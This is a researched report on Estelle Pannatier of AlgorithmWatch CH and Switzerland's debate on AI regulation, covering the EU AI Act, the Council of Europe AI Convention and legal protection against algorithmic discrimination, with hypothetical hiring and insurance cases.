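# Estelle Pannatier on AI regulation and algorithmic discrimination in Switzerland

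## Who Estelle Pannatier is and how Switzerland came to debate AI rules

Estelle Pannatier is Senior Policy Manager at AlgorithmWatch CH, a Swiss non-governmental organisation that investigates how algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) affect people and argues for binding rules on their use. Much of her work concerns laws that Switzerland has not yet passed. The country has no general AI law, and its government plans to open a first draft of new rules for comment in spring 2027.

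Pannatier has a master's degree in political anthropology and in communication and media sciences, according to her AlgorithmWatch CH staff profile, *Estelle Pannatier*. Immediately before joining the organisation, she worked on public policy for the digitalisation of Swiss education. Earlier, she had worked for the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, Swiss radio and television, and smartvote, an online platform that matches voters with candidates by their answers to political questions. She was Policy & Advocacy Manager by February 2023, when the University of Lausanne announced an online talk by her. She also covers subjects besides regulation. A conference biography headed *Estelle Pannatier* announces a talk on AI's energy and water consumption and on what sustainable AI might look like.

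Pannatier has few personal statements on record. In 2023 she shared the policy work with Angela Müller, AlgorithmWatch CH's executive director and head of policy and advocacy. The organisation's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023* (2024), credits that year's position papers to the organisation as a whole. This report therefore attributes a view to Pannatier only where she voiced or signed it, and attributes unsigned papers to AlgorithmWatch CH, even where advancing them was part of her job.

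### AlgorithmWatch CH

The Swiss organisation grew out of AlgorithmWatch in Berlin, which may not be its legal parent. When AlgorithmWatch announced the Swiss launch, it said the new organisation had its own team, a managing director, Anna Mätzener, and start-up money from a development fund of the retailer Migros. It also gave a local reason for the launch, which was that automated decision-making (ADM) systems, explained below, come under many different legal frameworks in Switzerland because the country is a federation.

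AlgorithmWatch CH is a *Verein*, the Swiss legal form for an association. It is legally separate from the German AlgorithmWatch, but their leadership overlaps. The Swiss association's earliest entry in the commercial register dates from 10 September 2020, according to the register mirror graph.swiss, which also lists Matthias Spielkamp of Berlin as chair of the board. Spielkamp co-founded the German organisation and directs it. Müller, a doctor of law who joined the Zurich office in 2021, runs that office and sits on AlgorithmWatch's executive board in Berlin. She became a shareholder of the German non-profit company in February 2024, as AlgorithmWatch (2024) reported. The link between the two organisations is useful in a debate about European law. For example, the Zurich staff and their Berlin colleagues together analysed the effects of the EU AI Act on Switzerland.

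It is a small organisation. The annual report shows income of about 573,000 Swiss francs in 2023, up from 384,000 in 2022. Staff costs made up about 87 per cent of spending. The report lists seven staff members, one of whom left at the end of the year, and an external research adviser. The Migros funding stopped at the end of 2023. By then the Mercator Foundation Switzerland had begun to support the organisation, which also received private donations, fees, and project grants from the EU's Horizon Europe research programme and the trade union syndicom.

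In its *Vision, Mission & Values*, AlgorithmWatch calls itself politically non-partisan and promises to take only money that leaves it free to address issues objectively. This commits it to independence from parties and funders, but it still takes positions on policy. In November 2023, for instance, AlgorithmWatch CH and the union syndicom drew up political demands for giving employees a say when employers use algorithms at work, in a project that syndicom helped to fund.

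AlgorithmWatch CH does research first and bases its demands on the findings. In June 2023 it launched the *Atlas of Automation*, a free online database of algorithmic systems used in Switzerland, which held around 150 entries by the end of that year. The atlas gives examples and is not meant to be a complete national survey. The staff also asked every cantonal administration which systems it was using, and concluded from the replies that the cantons themselves lacked an overview.

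Another investigation concerned the 2023 national elections. From August to October, AlgorithmWatch CH and the research group AI Forensics worked with the public broadcasters SRF and RTS to collect Microsoft Bing Chat's answers to questions about Swiss candidates and parties. Many answers were outdated, incomplete, misleading or wrong. These findings cannot be assumed to hold for today's chatbots, but they are the kind of evidence AlgorithmWatch CH likes to bring to politicians, because they come from testing a system that voters could actually use.

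The staff use this work to write position papers, then present their demands to policymakers. The 2023 papers covered algorithmic discrimination, transparency in public administration, AI in election campaigns, general-purpose AI, biometric recognition in public places, and employees' rights. That year AlgorithmWatch CH gave expert evidence to committees and party groups of the National Council, the larger chamber of Parliament, sent mailings to its members before sessions, and advised federal offices. It also took part in the advisory board on the Digital Switzerland strategy at the invitation of Elisabeth Baume-Schneider, a member of the government. Since 2020 it had been contributing proposals for the text of an AI treaty to the Council of Europe's negotiations.

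The other half of AlgorithmWatch CH's method is public pressure. In spring 2023, it and the group Digitale Gesellschaft sent the Swiss Federal Railways an open letter on behalf of more than 17,000 people. The railways had planned to monitor people in stations and sort them by age and sex, but dropped the plans after the letter. AlgorithmWatch CH credits the protest, and the timing fits, but a campaigning organisation's annual report is weak evidence of why a company changed its mind. The organisation also counted 150 media mentions and some 60 events in 2023, which show how active its team of seven was but are little evidence of whether it changed any votes in Bern.

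### What an automated decision-making system is

An automated decision-making (ADM) system makes predictions, recommendations or decisions about people, wholly or partly without human involvement. In Uster, a town in the canton of Zurich, an algorithm assigns pupils to school classes, which determines whom they spend the school day with. The software would still be an ADM system if a school official checked the class lists before they took effect, because the term also covers decisions that software only prepares.

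The journalist Samuel Hufschmid investigated the Uster algorithm on an AlgorithmWatch fellowship. He found such a system promising specifically when a school uses it with the express aim of making opportunities more equal. His conclusion shows that AlgorithmWatch CH does not treat every automated decision as a harm. The organisation's *Atlas of Automation Switzerland* lists other systems, including chatbots at social benefits agencies and scoring algorithms that decide on credit.

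None of this requires advanced AI. The *Atlas der Automatisierung*, published by AlgorithmWatch's German organisation, found that ADM systems in Germany rarely used neural networks, the technique behind today's AI models. Most were programs that calculate, weigh and sort data according to fixed rules. AlgorithmWatch no longer updates that atlas, and the newer Swiss one also counts systems that generate content. The older finding still explains why the organisation speaks of "algorithms and AI", since a rule-based program can refuse someone a loan just as effectively as a neural network can.

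### How a Swiss federal law comes about

A federal law usually starts with the Federal Council, the seven-member Swiss government, which has one of its departments write a draft. Cantons, parties and organisations then comment on the draft in a formal consultation before it goes to Parliament. The government opens consultations on new or amended laws and on major international treaties, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Consultation procedure*.

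After the consultation, the government submits a final draft to Parliament with a dispatch, a report that explains it in detail. The two chambers, the National Council and the Council of States, consider the bill in turn and pass it back and forth until they agree on one text. Under the Federal Constitution, voters can then force a popular vote, called an optional referendum, by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days. Eight cantons can also force one, according to ch.ch, the official guide to Swiss public life. The Federal Council can bring the law into force only after the 100 days have passed or voters have approved it.

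The consultation matters a great deal to a group such as AlgorithmWatch CH, which holds no political seats, because it is the only stage at which organisations are formally invited to respond in writing to a concrete text. Before the consultation, they can only lobby for what the text should contain, and afterwards they depend on members of Parliament to take up their amendments.

Besides federal law, Switzerland has cantonal laws, made by cantonal parliaments, as ch.ch notes, and communal laws, made by communal parliaments or assemblies. Cantons and communes are largely responsible for schools, so a federal AI bill might leave a case like the Uster algorithm mostly to them.

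### From the mandate of 2023 to the consultation planned for 2027

The current process began on 22 November 2023, when the Federal Council (2023) instructed the Department of the Environment, Transport, Energy and Communications to prepare an overview of possible approaches to AI regulation by the end of 2024. The approaches had to build on existing Swiss law and be compatible with two sets of rules then still under negotiation: the EU AI Act and the AI Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Switzerland belongs to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU.

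The Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) led the work together with the Europe division of the foreign ministry. They drew on a group of 25 federal bodies and commissioned or wrote three background studies: a legal analysis, an overview of rules in individual sectors, and a comparison of 20 countries. OFCOM also discussed the work at several public meetings during 2024, and that September Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, invited experts from business, science and civil society to debate the options.

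The resulting document, OFCOM's *Etat des lieux sur la réglementation de l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), records growing calls in Switzerland for legal clarity about AI. Its footnote cites two examples, a parliamentary request by Marcel Dobler and a 2024 appeal in which AlgorithmWatch and a broad coalition asked the Federal Council to act against discrimination by AI. The footnote shows that the officials who prepared the decision knew of the appeal, but not that the appeal influenced the outcome.

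OFCOM's stocktaking covered federal law but not cantonal or communal law. The office set out options for the Federal Council, ordered from least to most new regulation. The first was to continue regulating topic by topic, without new overall measures. The next was to ratify the AI Convention, with either minimal or more extensive implementation in Swiss law. The last was to ratify it and also adopt rules modelled on the EU AI Act.

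On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council chose the middle option. Switzerland would ratify the AI Convention and amend its own law where the treaty required it. According to OFCOM's page *Artificial Intelligence* of the same date, amendments should apply to particular sectors as far as possible, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. The government also wanted measures without legal force, such as voluntary declarations or solutions that an industry works out for itself. Work on sectors such as healthcare and transport would continue, according to the Federal Council's *AI regulation* (2025). Amending existing laws field by field is known as the sectoral approach, and AlgorithmWatch CH's dispute with the government is largely about how far it can protect people.

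Rösti signed the AI Convention in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025, bringing the number of signatories to 15, according to the Council of Europe (2025). In *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Federal Council said the signature reaffirmed its commitment to responsible AI in line with fundamental rights. The signature declares an intention, and the treaty binds Switzerland only after Parliament approves it and Switzerland ratifies it.

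The Department of Justice and Police took the lead in drafting the bill. OFCOM and the Federal Chancellery, the latter in *Regulation of AI*, at first gave the end of 2026 as the date for a consultation draft. On 28 October 2026 the Federal Council took note of an interim report on the work, and OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) now puts the consultation in spring 2027.

In February 2025 OFCOM named transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision as the main areas for legislation. The October 2026 list of subjects adds risk assessment. The earlier list was explicitly not exhaustive, so the addition may only be a clarification, but it is still relevant to an organisation that wants authorities and companies to examine a system's risks before using it.

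The two documents the government released in October belong to the voluntary side of the plan and are not binding. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) describes them: an overview of current and planned measures in individual sectors, which OFCOM compiled from a survey of all federal offices, and a toolkit for associations and companies that want to write their own AI code of conduct. According to OFCOM, the toolkit contains ready-made passages at three levels of detail and a suggested procedure for agreeing on them.

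Twenty months after the decision to ratify, the voluntary part had produced usable results, but the public had not yet seen a draft of the binding part. A guide takes less time to write than a bill that several departments must agree on, so this order does not necessarily reflect a preference. Until the draft appears, Pannatier and her colleagues are left arguing over principles and headings. After the consultation, the bill still needs a dispatch, approval by two chambers and possibly a referendum, so new federal duties are unlikely to apply before 2028.

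## Binding AI rules after the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

Pannatier told the radio station RTN that the Federal Council lacks an overall vision for AI, according to a repost of the interview. She made a similar criticism of AI governance in general in *The concentration of opinion shaping power must be adressed*, an undated interview for Fondation Hirondelle, a Swiss foundation that supports independent media. She found it encouraging that the AI Convention deals with human rights and democracy, but said that AI governance "often lacks a comprehensive vision". She argued that governments need rules for developing and using AI, but that such a vision would also have them strengthen journalism, encourage alternative platforms and algorithms, teach democratic skills, and limit the power that a few companies have over markets and opinions.

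A field-by-field approach does not easily cover effects that belong to no single field. One of Pannatier's examples was the AI chatbot as a new gatekeeper between the media and the public. Switzerland is preparing a separate law on online platforms and search engines, which covers part of this problem. *Oui à la réglementation des plateformes* (2026), Digitale Gesellschaft's joint statement with AlgorithmWatch CH, supports that law but warns against leaving a gap for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video). Such a gap could easily arise if the officials drafting the platform law and those drafting the AI bill each expected the other law to cover chatbots.

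In *Which AI do we want?*, a longer version of the argument, Müller and Pannatier ask the Federal Council and Parliament for a framework that prevents harm and spreads the benefits of AI beyond a few large corporations. They want transparency and legal remedies for people affected by automated decisions, and accountability for platforms and AI providers that accept harm to public debate for the sake of profit. The paper also covers energy and water use, carbon emissions and the sometimes precarious working conditions of people who label training data in poorer countries.

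Much of this is not AI law in the usual sense. Media funding, school curricula and competition policy have their own statutes and ministries, and no AI bill could contain them all. The Federal Council could therefore have an overall strategy while amending existing laws field by field, and a general AI law would not guarantee one. Neither the Hirondelle interview nor the summary of the position paper calls for a single Swiss AI act. The criticism is stronger when applied to what the government leaves out than to how it drafts the rules.

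The government's own research supports both general AI rules and separate rules for each sector. In its overview of sector rules, OFCOM found that AI raises similar problems across sectors, chiefly opaque decisions, data protection and discrimination, which favours addressing them once in general rules. But it also found that the importance of these problems differs by sector, a reason to set priorities separately in health law and transport law. The government plans to combine the two approaches, but it is not yet clear how much the general rules will cover.

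### The EU AI Act and its reach into Switzerland

The EU AI Act is a general law that sorts uses of AI by risk and places heavier duties on the more dangerous ones. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them worse in unrelated areas of life. The high-risk category, one level below the bans, includes systems for hiring and firing, according to Swissinfo's *Can Switzerland steer a safe course to AI innovation?* Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Some systems are subject to lighter transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. Most other systems face few or no new duties. General-purpose models, which can be used for many different purposes, have separate rules.

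The EU AI Act applies to Swiss providers that put an AI system on the EU market, and to Swiss providers and users whose system produces output for use in the EU. A Zurich firm that uses AI to rank job applicants for a client in Munich therefore comes under the Act, even if the software runs only on Swiss servers.

People who live and apply for jobs in Switzerland gain much less from the EU AI Act. They may benefit indirectly, because a Swiss manufacturer that has tested its product for the EU market will probably sell the same product at home. But the Act places no duties on a Swiss employer that uses the product only for Swiss jobs, and it gives rejected applicants no Swiss authority to complain to.

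Even inside the EU, some of the protections have yet to take effect. The bans have applied since February 2025. According to ICTjournal's *L’UE impose désormais le marquage des contenus générés par IA* (2026), further provisions took effect on 2 August 2026, notably on transparency, the labelling of deepfakes and the duties of general-purpose model providers. Most high-risk duties, including those for hiring systems, were originally due to apply from the same date. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. ICTjournal does not list these duties among the main changes of August 2026, so EU employers may not have to comply with them yet.

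Pannatier has criticised the Act for protecting too little. In January 2024, a few months before the EU adopted it, Müller and Pannatier attacked both the Act and the draft AI Convention in the press release *Europe’s Approach to AI regulation*. Pannatier's quotation there is about national security, which both texts exempt. She said that governments' security advocates, as well as private companies, had lobbied their interests into the rules, and called the result "simply unacceptable" given what AI systems can do to people. Her examples were curating news and advertisements, selecting job applicants, surveilling migrants and deciding where to send police. A national security exemption would not normally cover selecting job applicants, so that example shows how widely AI affects people rather than what the exemption permits.

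The rest of the release objects that private firms are exempt from assessing a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and from registering its use in a public database. It also warns that providers could avoid the high-risk duties by declaring that their system performs only a preparatory or narrow procedural task.

Both points are partly right about the Act as adopted. Some private users, including companies that provide public services or use AI to check creditworthiness, must assess effects on fundamental rights, but ordinary employers do not have to. The Act also has an exception for preparatory tasks, but providers cannot use it for systems that profile people, as most software for ranking job applicants does.

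### What the AI Convention requires

In *Das Rahmenübereinkommen des Europarats über KI und Menschenrechte, Demokratie und Rechtsstaatlichkeit*, Woll contrasts the EU AI Act's risk categories with the AI Convention's basis in ethics and human rights. The Act sets rules for companies, while the Convention sets goals that states must achieve and largely leaves the means to them.

A state that ratifies the Council of Europe convention must ensure that AI systems respect principles such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy throughout their life cycle. People whose human rights are significantly affected by a system must be able to get enough information to contest a decision, and to complain to a competent authority. States must ensure that risks are identified, assessed and reduced, and must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. They also need an oversight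 body that can work independently.

These duties apply fully to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, each state must either apply the treaty's principles and duties directly or address the risks through other appropriate measures, and it must declare which option it has chosen. States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, although other human rights law still applies to those activities. The treaty does not cover national defence.

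Civil society groups had tried to prevent both gaps. AlgorithmWatch and more than 30 other organisations published a first open letter in January 2024. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, joined that appeal on 25 January, according to its *Civil society coalition calls for a comprehensive AI Convention* (2024). AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), dated 5 March, had the support of over 90 organisations. Before the last round of talks, they demanded that the treaty cover the public and private sectors equally and contain no blanket exemptions for national security and defence. Besides digital rights groups, the signatories included Reporters Without Borders, Public Eye and EUROMIL, a European federation of military associations and trade unions, whose members work in a field that some governments wanted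 to exempt.

Pannatier directed her criticism at Switzerland, which chaired the negotiations. "We expect more from Switzerland than a wait-and-see attitude," she said in the press release that accompanied the letter (Müller and Pannatier, *The Council of Europe's Convention on AI*). She wanted Switzerland to make sure that the treaty protected fundamental rights, especially when companies develop and use AI. According to the release, the words "national security" worried the organisation because they could cover facial recognition in public places, AI at borders and the scanning of social media profiles. Lütz (2024), who studied AI and gender equality, also called the Swiss position cautious and wait-and-see.

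The coalition got neither demand in full. For companies, the negotiators settled on what CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* calls a differentiated approach, which is weaker than equal coverage but stronger than the exemption the letter had warned of. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly then urged member states to accept, when they ratify the treaty, that it applies fully to private actors, but this appeal is not binding. The decision about Swiss companies is therefore now Switzerland's, and AlgorithmWatch CH has repeated its argument there.

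### AlgorithmWatch CH's demands of May 2025

Two months after Switzerland signed the treaty, AlgorithmWatch CH published a briefing with no named author, *Quand les algorithmes et l'IA (co)décident* (2025). The organisation welcomed the signature as an important signal but argued that only determined and ambitious implementation would reliably protect fundamental rights.

The first condition is that binding rules cover private as well as public users. Companies use algorithms to assess job applications, rate employees, calculate insurance benefits and check creditworthiness, and these decisions can matter as much to a person as those of a public authority. AlgorithmWatch CH wants companies to assess and reduce the risks of these systems through impact assessments or independent audits. This is partly to stop companies from making decisions about people with "AI snake oil", meaning scientifically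 unfounded and ethically irresponsible systems. The organisation also wants a discrimination ban that binds private parties.

The second condition is that Switzerland also write rules for national security, the army and defence, which the treaty leaves out. AlgorithmWatch CH wants these rules because people in these areas are often already in a vulnerable position. The treaty sets only a minimum, so states may go further.

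Whoever makes a decision, the person affected should be told if an algorithm contributed to it, even if a human took the final step. In sensitive cases, they should have a right to an explanation and to the information they need to appeal. Under certain conditions, they should be able to object to the use of the system. Appeals should be cheap and easy to make. Associations should also be able to file complaints, which would help when no single person can see the pattern of discrimination.

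For some uses, AlgorithmWatch CH considers safeguards insufficient and proposes bans:

- biometric recognition in publicly accessible places, both live and from recordings
- collecting facial images in bulk from the internet
- emotion recognition, with narrow exceptions, for example to help people with disabilities
- sorting people by sensitive characteristics on the basis of biometric data
- some forms of predictive policing that rely on complex algorithms
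- social scoring by authorities or companies

The bans would also cover selling and exporting the technology, so they would apply even to Swiss manufacturers that sell only abroad. Those manufacturers could fairly object that competitors elsewhere face no such limit. Several of the bans go further than EU law. The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and it permits police to identify faces in recordings under certain conditions.

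To enforce these rules, the organisation wants independent, coordinated supervisory bodies with enough money and expertise, ideally with an advisory council drawn from academia and civil society. The treaty already requires independent oversight, so the dispute is likely to be about budgets and powers.

AlgorithmWatch CH also wants the main rules in statutes, and warns against leaving too much to technical standards bodies, whose work it considers opaque and dominated by industry. According to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026), a later government meeting on implementing the treaty, held in February 2026, focused on voluntary commitments by industries, codes of ethics and standards. These could supplement a law, and AlgorithmWatch CH does not reject them as such, but it would object if they replaced one.

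### The case for relying on existing law

The Federal Council sees no legal gap that would require a general AI act. The Federal Office of Justice examined federal law against the AI Convention and concluded that existing law already applies to AI, though ratification would require changes. *Swiss AI Regulation*, a summary of that analysis by the law firm Homburger, lists greater transparency and the assessment of effects on fundamental rights among the additions needed. According to OFCOM, the government aims to strengthen Switzerland as a place for innovation, protect fundamental rights, including economic freedom, and increase public trust in AI. On this view, a law modelled on the EU's would impose costs on many harmless uses to reach a few harmful ones.

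The Swiss business federation economiesuisse also welcomed the decision, in *Bonne nouvelle du Conseil fédéral* (2025), published the day it was announced, and asked the government to adapt existing law only in targeted ways. Two weeks later, in *Réglementer l’intelligence artificielle de manière avisée* (2025), it defended a "technology-neutral" framework based on principles. A technology-neutral rule forbids a result, such as an unjustified dismissal, whatever tool led to it. Lawmakers do not have to define AI, or to rewrite the rule when the technology changes. Because AI is developing so fast, that is a serious advantage over a statute that took the EU three years to negotiate.

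The federation economiesuisse also argues that the United States leads in AI and other countries are investing heavily, so a small country needs well-judged rules as well as money to keep up. It opposes a specific AI law, especially one modelled on the EU's. Erich Herzog, its head of competition and regulation, told Swissinfo that a principle-based framework gives legal clarity and can attract investors.

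Gabriel Meier, who advises companies at the law firm MLL Legal, does not share this view. He told Swissinfo that Switzerland would do better with a cross-sector law close to the EU AI Act, because Swiss companies active in the EU must comply with the Act anyway. Exporters could find a second, different set of Swiss rules more trouble than one shared set, while companies that sell only in Switzerland could find the shared set more trouble.

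In a statement to Swissinfo, AlgorithmWatch called the government's decision "a step in the right direction" but timid and short-sighted. Pannatier has also questioned whether every use of AI counts as innovation. According to the description of TechTalk's *La gouvernance numérique au défi de l'IA*, a podcast for businesses in French-speaking Switzerland, she uses the word "hype" for companies that adopt AI mainly as marketing. This criticism does not answer economiesuisse, since rules can burden useful products as well as useless ones.

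Members of Parliament have asked the government why it planned no explicit bans, for instance on social scoring, and why the country should wait until the end of 2026 for a draft. The Federal Council replied in May 2025, and datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law, reproduces the questions. The debate has since widened to the dangers of AI more generally. In September 2026 the Social Democrat Baptiste Hurni, a member of the Council of States, warned in a newspaper column that minimal regulation brings maximal danger. Hurni (2026), in *IA*, says Switzerland has a decisive role because Geneva will host an AI summit in June 2027.

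Pannatier's criticisms concern systems that already affect people. The January 2024 press release went further and described an AI takeover as an unrealistic scenario that technology companies used to explain their calls for regulation. That was almost three years ago, and she and the organisation may have changed their views since.

### A hiring tool used only in Switzerland

Suppose a retailer in Bern receives 400 applications for ten jobs. A Swiss-made program ranks them, and a personnel officer reads the top 40. The program learned from the retailer's past hiring decisions and gives lower scores to applicants with career gaps, which affects mothers more than others. A woman in 250th place receives a standard rejection.

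The EU AI Act does not help her, because neither the program nor its output reaches the EU. Swiss law helps her more because it is technology-neutral. The Gender Equality Act prohibits sex discrimination in hiring whether a manager or a program causes it, so economiesuisse is right that Parliament need not pass an AI law to make such discrimination unlawful.

The applicant would have difficulty finding out that the retailer had used a program. Article 21 of the Data Protection Act generally requires a company to inform people about a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has serious consequences for them. They can then ask for a human to review it. If the personnel officer glanced down the whole list before approving the rejections, the retailer could argue that a human had decided and that it did not have to inform her. That argument becomes weaker the more superficial the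 human check was, but she could not dispute it without knowing about the program.

AlgorithmWatch CH wants the duty to inform people to cover partly automated decisions too, and in its briefing it suggests amending Article 21 to do this. That would be a targeted change to an existing law, which is the method economiesuisse defends. So the sectoral approach is not the applicant's obstacle in this case, and the two sides could in theory support the same amendment.

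They would still disagree about what should happen before the retailer uses the program. The applicant gets information only after she is rejected, and she cannot tell from one rejection that the program treats mothers worse. Detecting that requires comparing results across many applications, as an impact assessment or audit would. A small employer could reasonably object to paying for one itself. The manufacturer could do much of the testing once for all its customers, although a program that learns from each employer's own records would also need some checking on site.

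The AI Convention leaves open whether the retailer must do any of this, since Switzerland may choose other measures for private companies, such as a code of conduct for the retail trade. A careful employer might sign the code and test its program properly, but one that suspects its program would fail has good reason not to sign, and the woman in 250th place cannot make it do so.

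## Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination

The rejected applicant in Bern could at least rely on the Gender Equality Act. If the program had marked her down for her origin or age instead, no comparable Swiss statute would apply to the retailer. AlgorithmWatch CH wants Parliament to change that.

Algorithmic discrimination is unjustified unequal treatment of people that results from the design, data or use of an algorithmic system. An insurer that charges a driver more after three accidents is not discriminating, because it has a good reason to treat that driver differently.

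### How a system comes to discriminate

*Protection contre la discrimination algorithmique*, an unsigned position paper published by AlgorithmWatch CH in September 2023, first explains how data can lead to discrimination. A learning system learns patterns from past records, as the Bern retailer's program did, and one trained on data about mostly male managers may learn to prefer men. Deleting the gender column does not reliably prevent this, because first names and hobbies also hint at gender.

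A proxy variable is a seemingly neutral piece of data that stands in for a protected characteristic. Thirty years of work experience means that an applicant is probably at least 45, and a postcode can suggest income or origin. When the British government cancelled school exams because of the COVID-19 pandemic, it calculated grades partly from each school's earlier results. Many strong pupils at weaker schools received marks that were too low, which disadvantaged poorer families.

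People also choose what a model measures and how each factor counts. The Austrian employment service used an algorithm to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work again, and it deducted points for care duties only from women. A mother and a father with the same children and qualifications could therefore receive different scores. The model reflected a real pattern, since childcare has mostly fallen to women and has harmed men's careers less. But even an accurate prediction can lead to discrimination. If an office gives less support to people with poor prospects, mothers get less help because earlier mothers fared badly, and their own chances fall further.

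An office could also use the same score to give mothers extra help, so the purpose matters. Developers who are told only that a system should cut costs have no reason to build in equal treatment. Even a carefully tested system can lead to discrimination, for example if facial recognition software works equally well on everyone but police use it mainly on people of colour. Staff may also question a system less the longer they work with it. Because of this habit, known as automation bias, a system meant to advise staff can end up making their decisions.

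Some systems create a feedback loop by producing data that seem to confirm their predictions. If a program sends more patrols to one district, officers find more offences there, while similar offences elsewhere go unnoticed. Based on these new records, the program sends even more patrols to the district.

Discrimination can also be based on a combination of characteristics, which lawyers call intersectional discrimination. A program could treat women as a group and immigrants as a group fairly, yet give immigrant women low scores. Anyone who checked only one characteristic at a time would miss this.

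Nearly all the cases AlgorithmWatch CH cites, including the Dutch benefits scandal, come from other countries. They are good evidence of how algorithmic discrimination arises, but not of how often it happens in Switzerland.

### A car insurance premium under Swiss law

Article 8(2) of the Swiss Constitution forbids discrimination on grounds such as origin, sex, age, language, social position or disability. The list is open, so courts can recognise further grounds. AlgorithmWatch CH sees three gaps in this protection: in principle the ban binds only the state, it does not fit discrimination that works through proxies or has large-scale effects, and victims can rarely detect or prove the harm.

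Ursula Schneider Schüttel, president of the Federal Commission against Racism (CFR in French, EKR in German), said in November 2025 that some Swiss car insurers use AI-based models to set premiums. She said young men without a typically Swiss surname end up paying more, according to Swissinfo's *AI-driven discrimination*.

In a hypothetical example, two 24-year-old customers of a car insurer, Meier and Krasniqi, have the same car and the same clean driving record, but Meier pays 1,200 francs a year and Krasniqi pays 1,500. The insurer's model was trained on past claims and uses surname and postcode, although nobody at the company set it up to consider origin.

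Krasniqi cannot rely on Article 8 against a private insurer. The Constitution obliges the state to work against discrimination between private parties, but Parliament has passed no general law that forbids it. Braun Binder, Thouvenin and colleagues (2025), in *Protection contre la discrimination algorithmique*, a legal opinion for two federal commissions, examined what else people in his position could try:

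- **Article 28 of the Civil Code** protects a person's "personality", meaning what makes someone an individual worthy of protection. Some legal scholars hold that discrimination always violates it, but the Federal Supreme Court has not confirmed this.
- **Article 2 of the Civil Code** forbids the abuse of rights. The opinion gives higher car premiums for people of a certain origin as a possible example, but only where the discrimination is intentional. Krasniqi's insurer intended nothing.
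- **Article 261bis of the Criminal Code** forbids refusing someone a public service because of ethnic origin. Krasniqi's insurer did not refuse him. It sold him a dearer policy.

Even if Article 8 bound the insurer, the company could reply that it had recorded only names and addresses, never origin. The harm is also unusually widespread, because a model applies the same pattern to every quote, whereas a prejudiced clerk overcharges only the customers at one desk. The higher price could also create a feedback loop. If careful drivers with foreign surnames move to a cheaper insurer, those who stay may have more accidents on average, and the next year's data will seem to justify the higher price.

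Postcodes are harder to judge than surnames. A postcode may reflect heavy traffic or frequent car thefts, so an insurer might be able to justify using it even if immigrants pay more on average. A court would have to ask how much of the price difference is due to traffic and theft.

Krasniqi would probably never get that far, because he sees only his own quote, not Meier's. If the insurer fully automated the premium calculation, data protection law may entitle him to learn the logic behind it, but not to see other customers' data. Few people would go to court over 300 francs a year, but with 20,000 such customers, also an invented number, the insurer would collect an extra six million francs annually.

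### What AlgorithmWatch CH wants to change

AlgorithmWatch CH proposes a general ban on discrimination by private actors, possibly in a framework law on equal treatment. This would give Krasniqi a claim against his insurer. If the ban also covered proxies, the insurer could not defend itself by saying it had used only names and addresses. Covering combined characteristics would help if the model raised prices only for young men with foreign-sounding names. The organisation also wants protection where discrimination is systemic and nobody can clearly identify the individual victims.

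To make a claim easier to win, it would put the burden of proof primarily on the accused company. The insurer would have to show that it had not discriminated and had done everything possible to prevent unequal treatment. Customers could share the cost of a case through collective actions, which civil society organisations could also bring.

Finally, companies and authorities that provide or use algorithmic systems would have to undergo standardised, independent audits and carry out regular impact assessments, which check and document the risks a system poses to fundamental rights. Comparing many results at once, as with the hiring program in Bern, would probably do more to uncover cases like Krasniqi's than any change in court procedure.

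### The campaign and Pannatier's part in it

In November 2023 AlgorithmWatch CH and four other organisations issued joint demands for AI rules. Digitale Gesellschaft's *Zivilgesellschaftliche Grundsatzforderungen zur Regulierung von Künstlicher Intelligenz und automatisierten Entscheidungssystemen* (2023) calls for protection against discrimination by automated systems and for using those systems to uncover discriminatory patterns.

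A public appeal, "Artificial Intelligence Without Discrimination", followed in 2024. AlgorithmWatch CH, CAIDP Europe (the European branch of the Center for AI and Digital Policy) and 43 other organisations backed it. Members of the public could sign until 23 September.

In June 2025, AlgorithmWatch CH published a call titled *Report algorithmic discrimination!* Reports from the public could supply some of the Swiss cases that the 2023 position paper lacked, but people can only report discrimination they notice.

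As part of a broader campaign, the Federal Commission against Racism (CFR) marked its 30th anniversary that month with the *Manifeste pour une loi générale sur l’égalité de traitement en Suisse*, in which it demands a general equal treatment law. Le Temps (2025) reported on the manifesto and cited a federal survey in which 17 per cent of the population said in 2024 that they had experienced racial discrimination in the previous five years. That figure covers all racial discrimination, whether or not software was involved.

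On 26 March 2026 the human rights organisation humanrights.ch published *Ensemble pour une protection efficace contre la discrimination!*, a call for effective protection against discrimination. The call mentions discrimination in housing and at work, and describes automated systems as a growing source of it.

Pannatier's documented role here is small. When the two federal commissions presented the legal opinion in November 2025, the CFR programme listed Müller on the panel. But Pannatier signed *Which AI do we want?* with Müller, which calls for legal remedies. AlgorithmWatch CH (2024) also published the paper in German.

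Her clearest link to the equal treatment campaign is a national conference in Bern on 12 November 2026. The programme, EKR's *Nationale Tagung zu einem allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetz*, lists her on a panel with Cyrielle Huguenot of the Swiss trade union federation. Their topic was how one general law could serve everyone while still accounting for the differences between forms of discrimination, including newer ones caused by AI. The listing shows that the organisers wanted her expertise on the subject, but it does not show what she argued.

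### The legal opinion of November 2025

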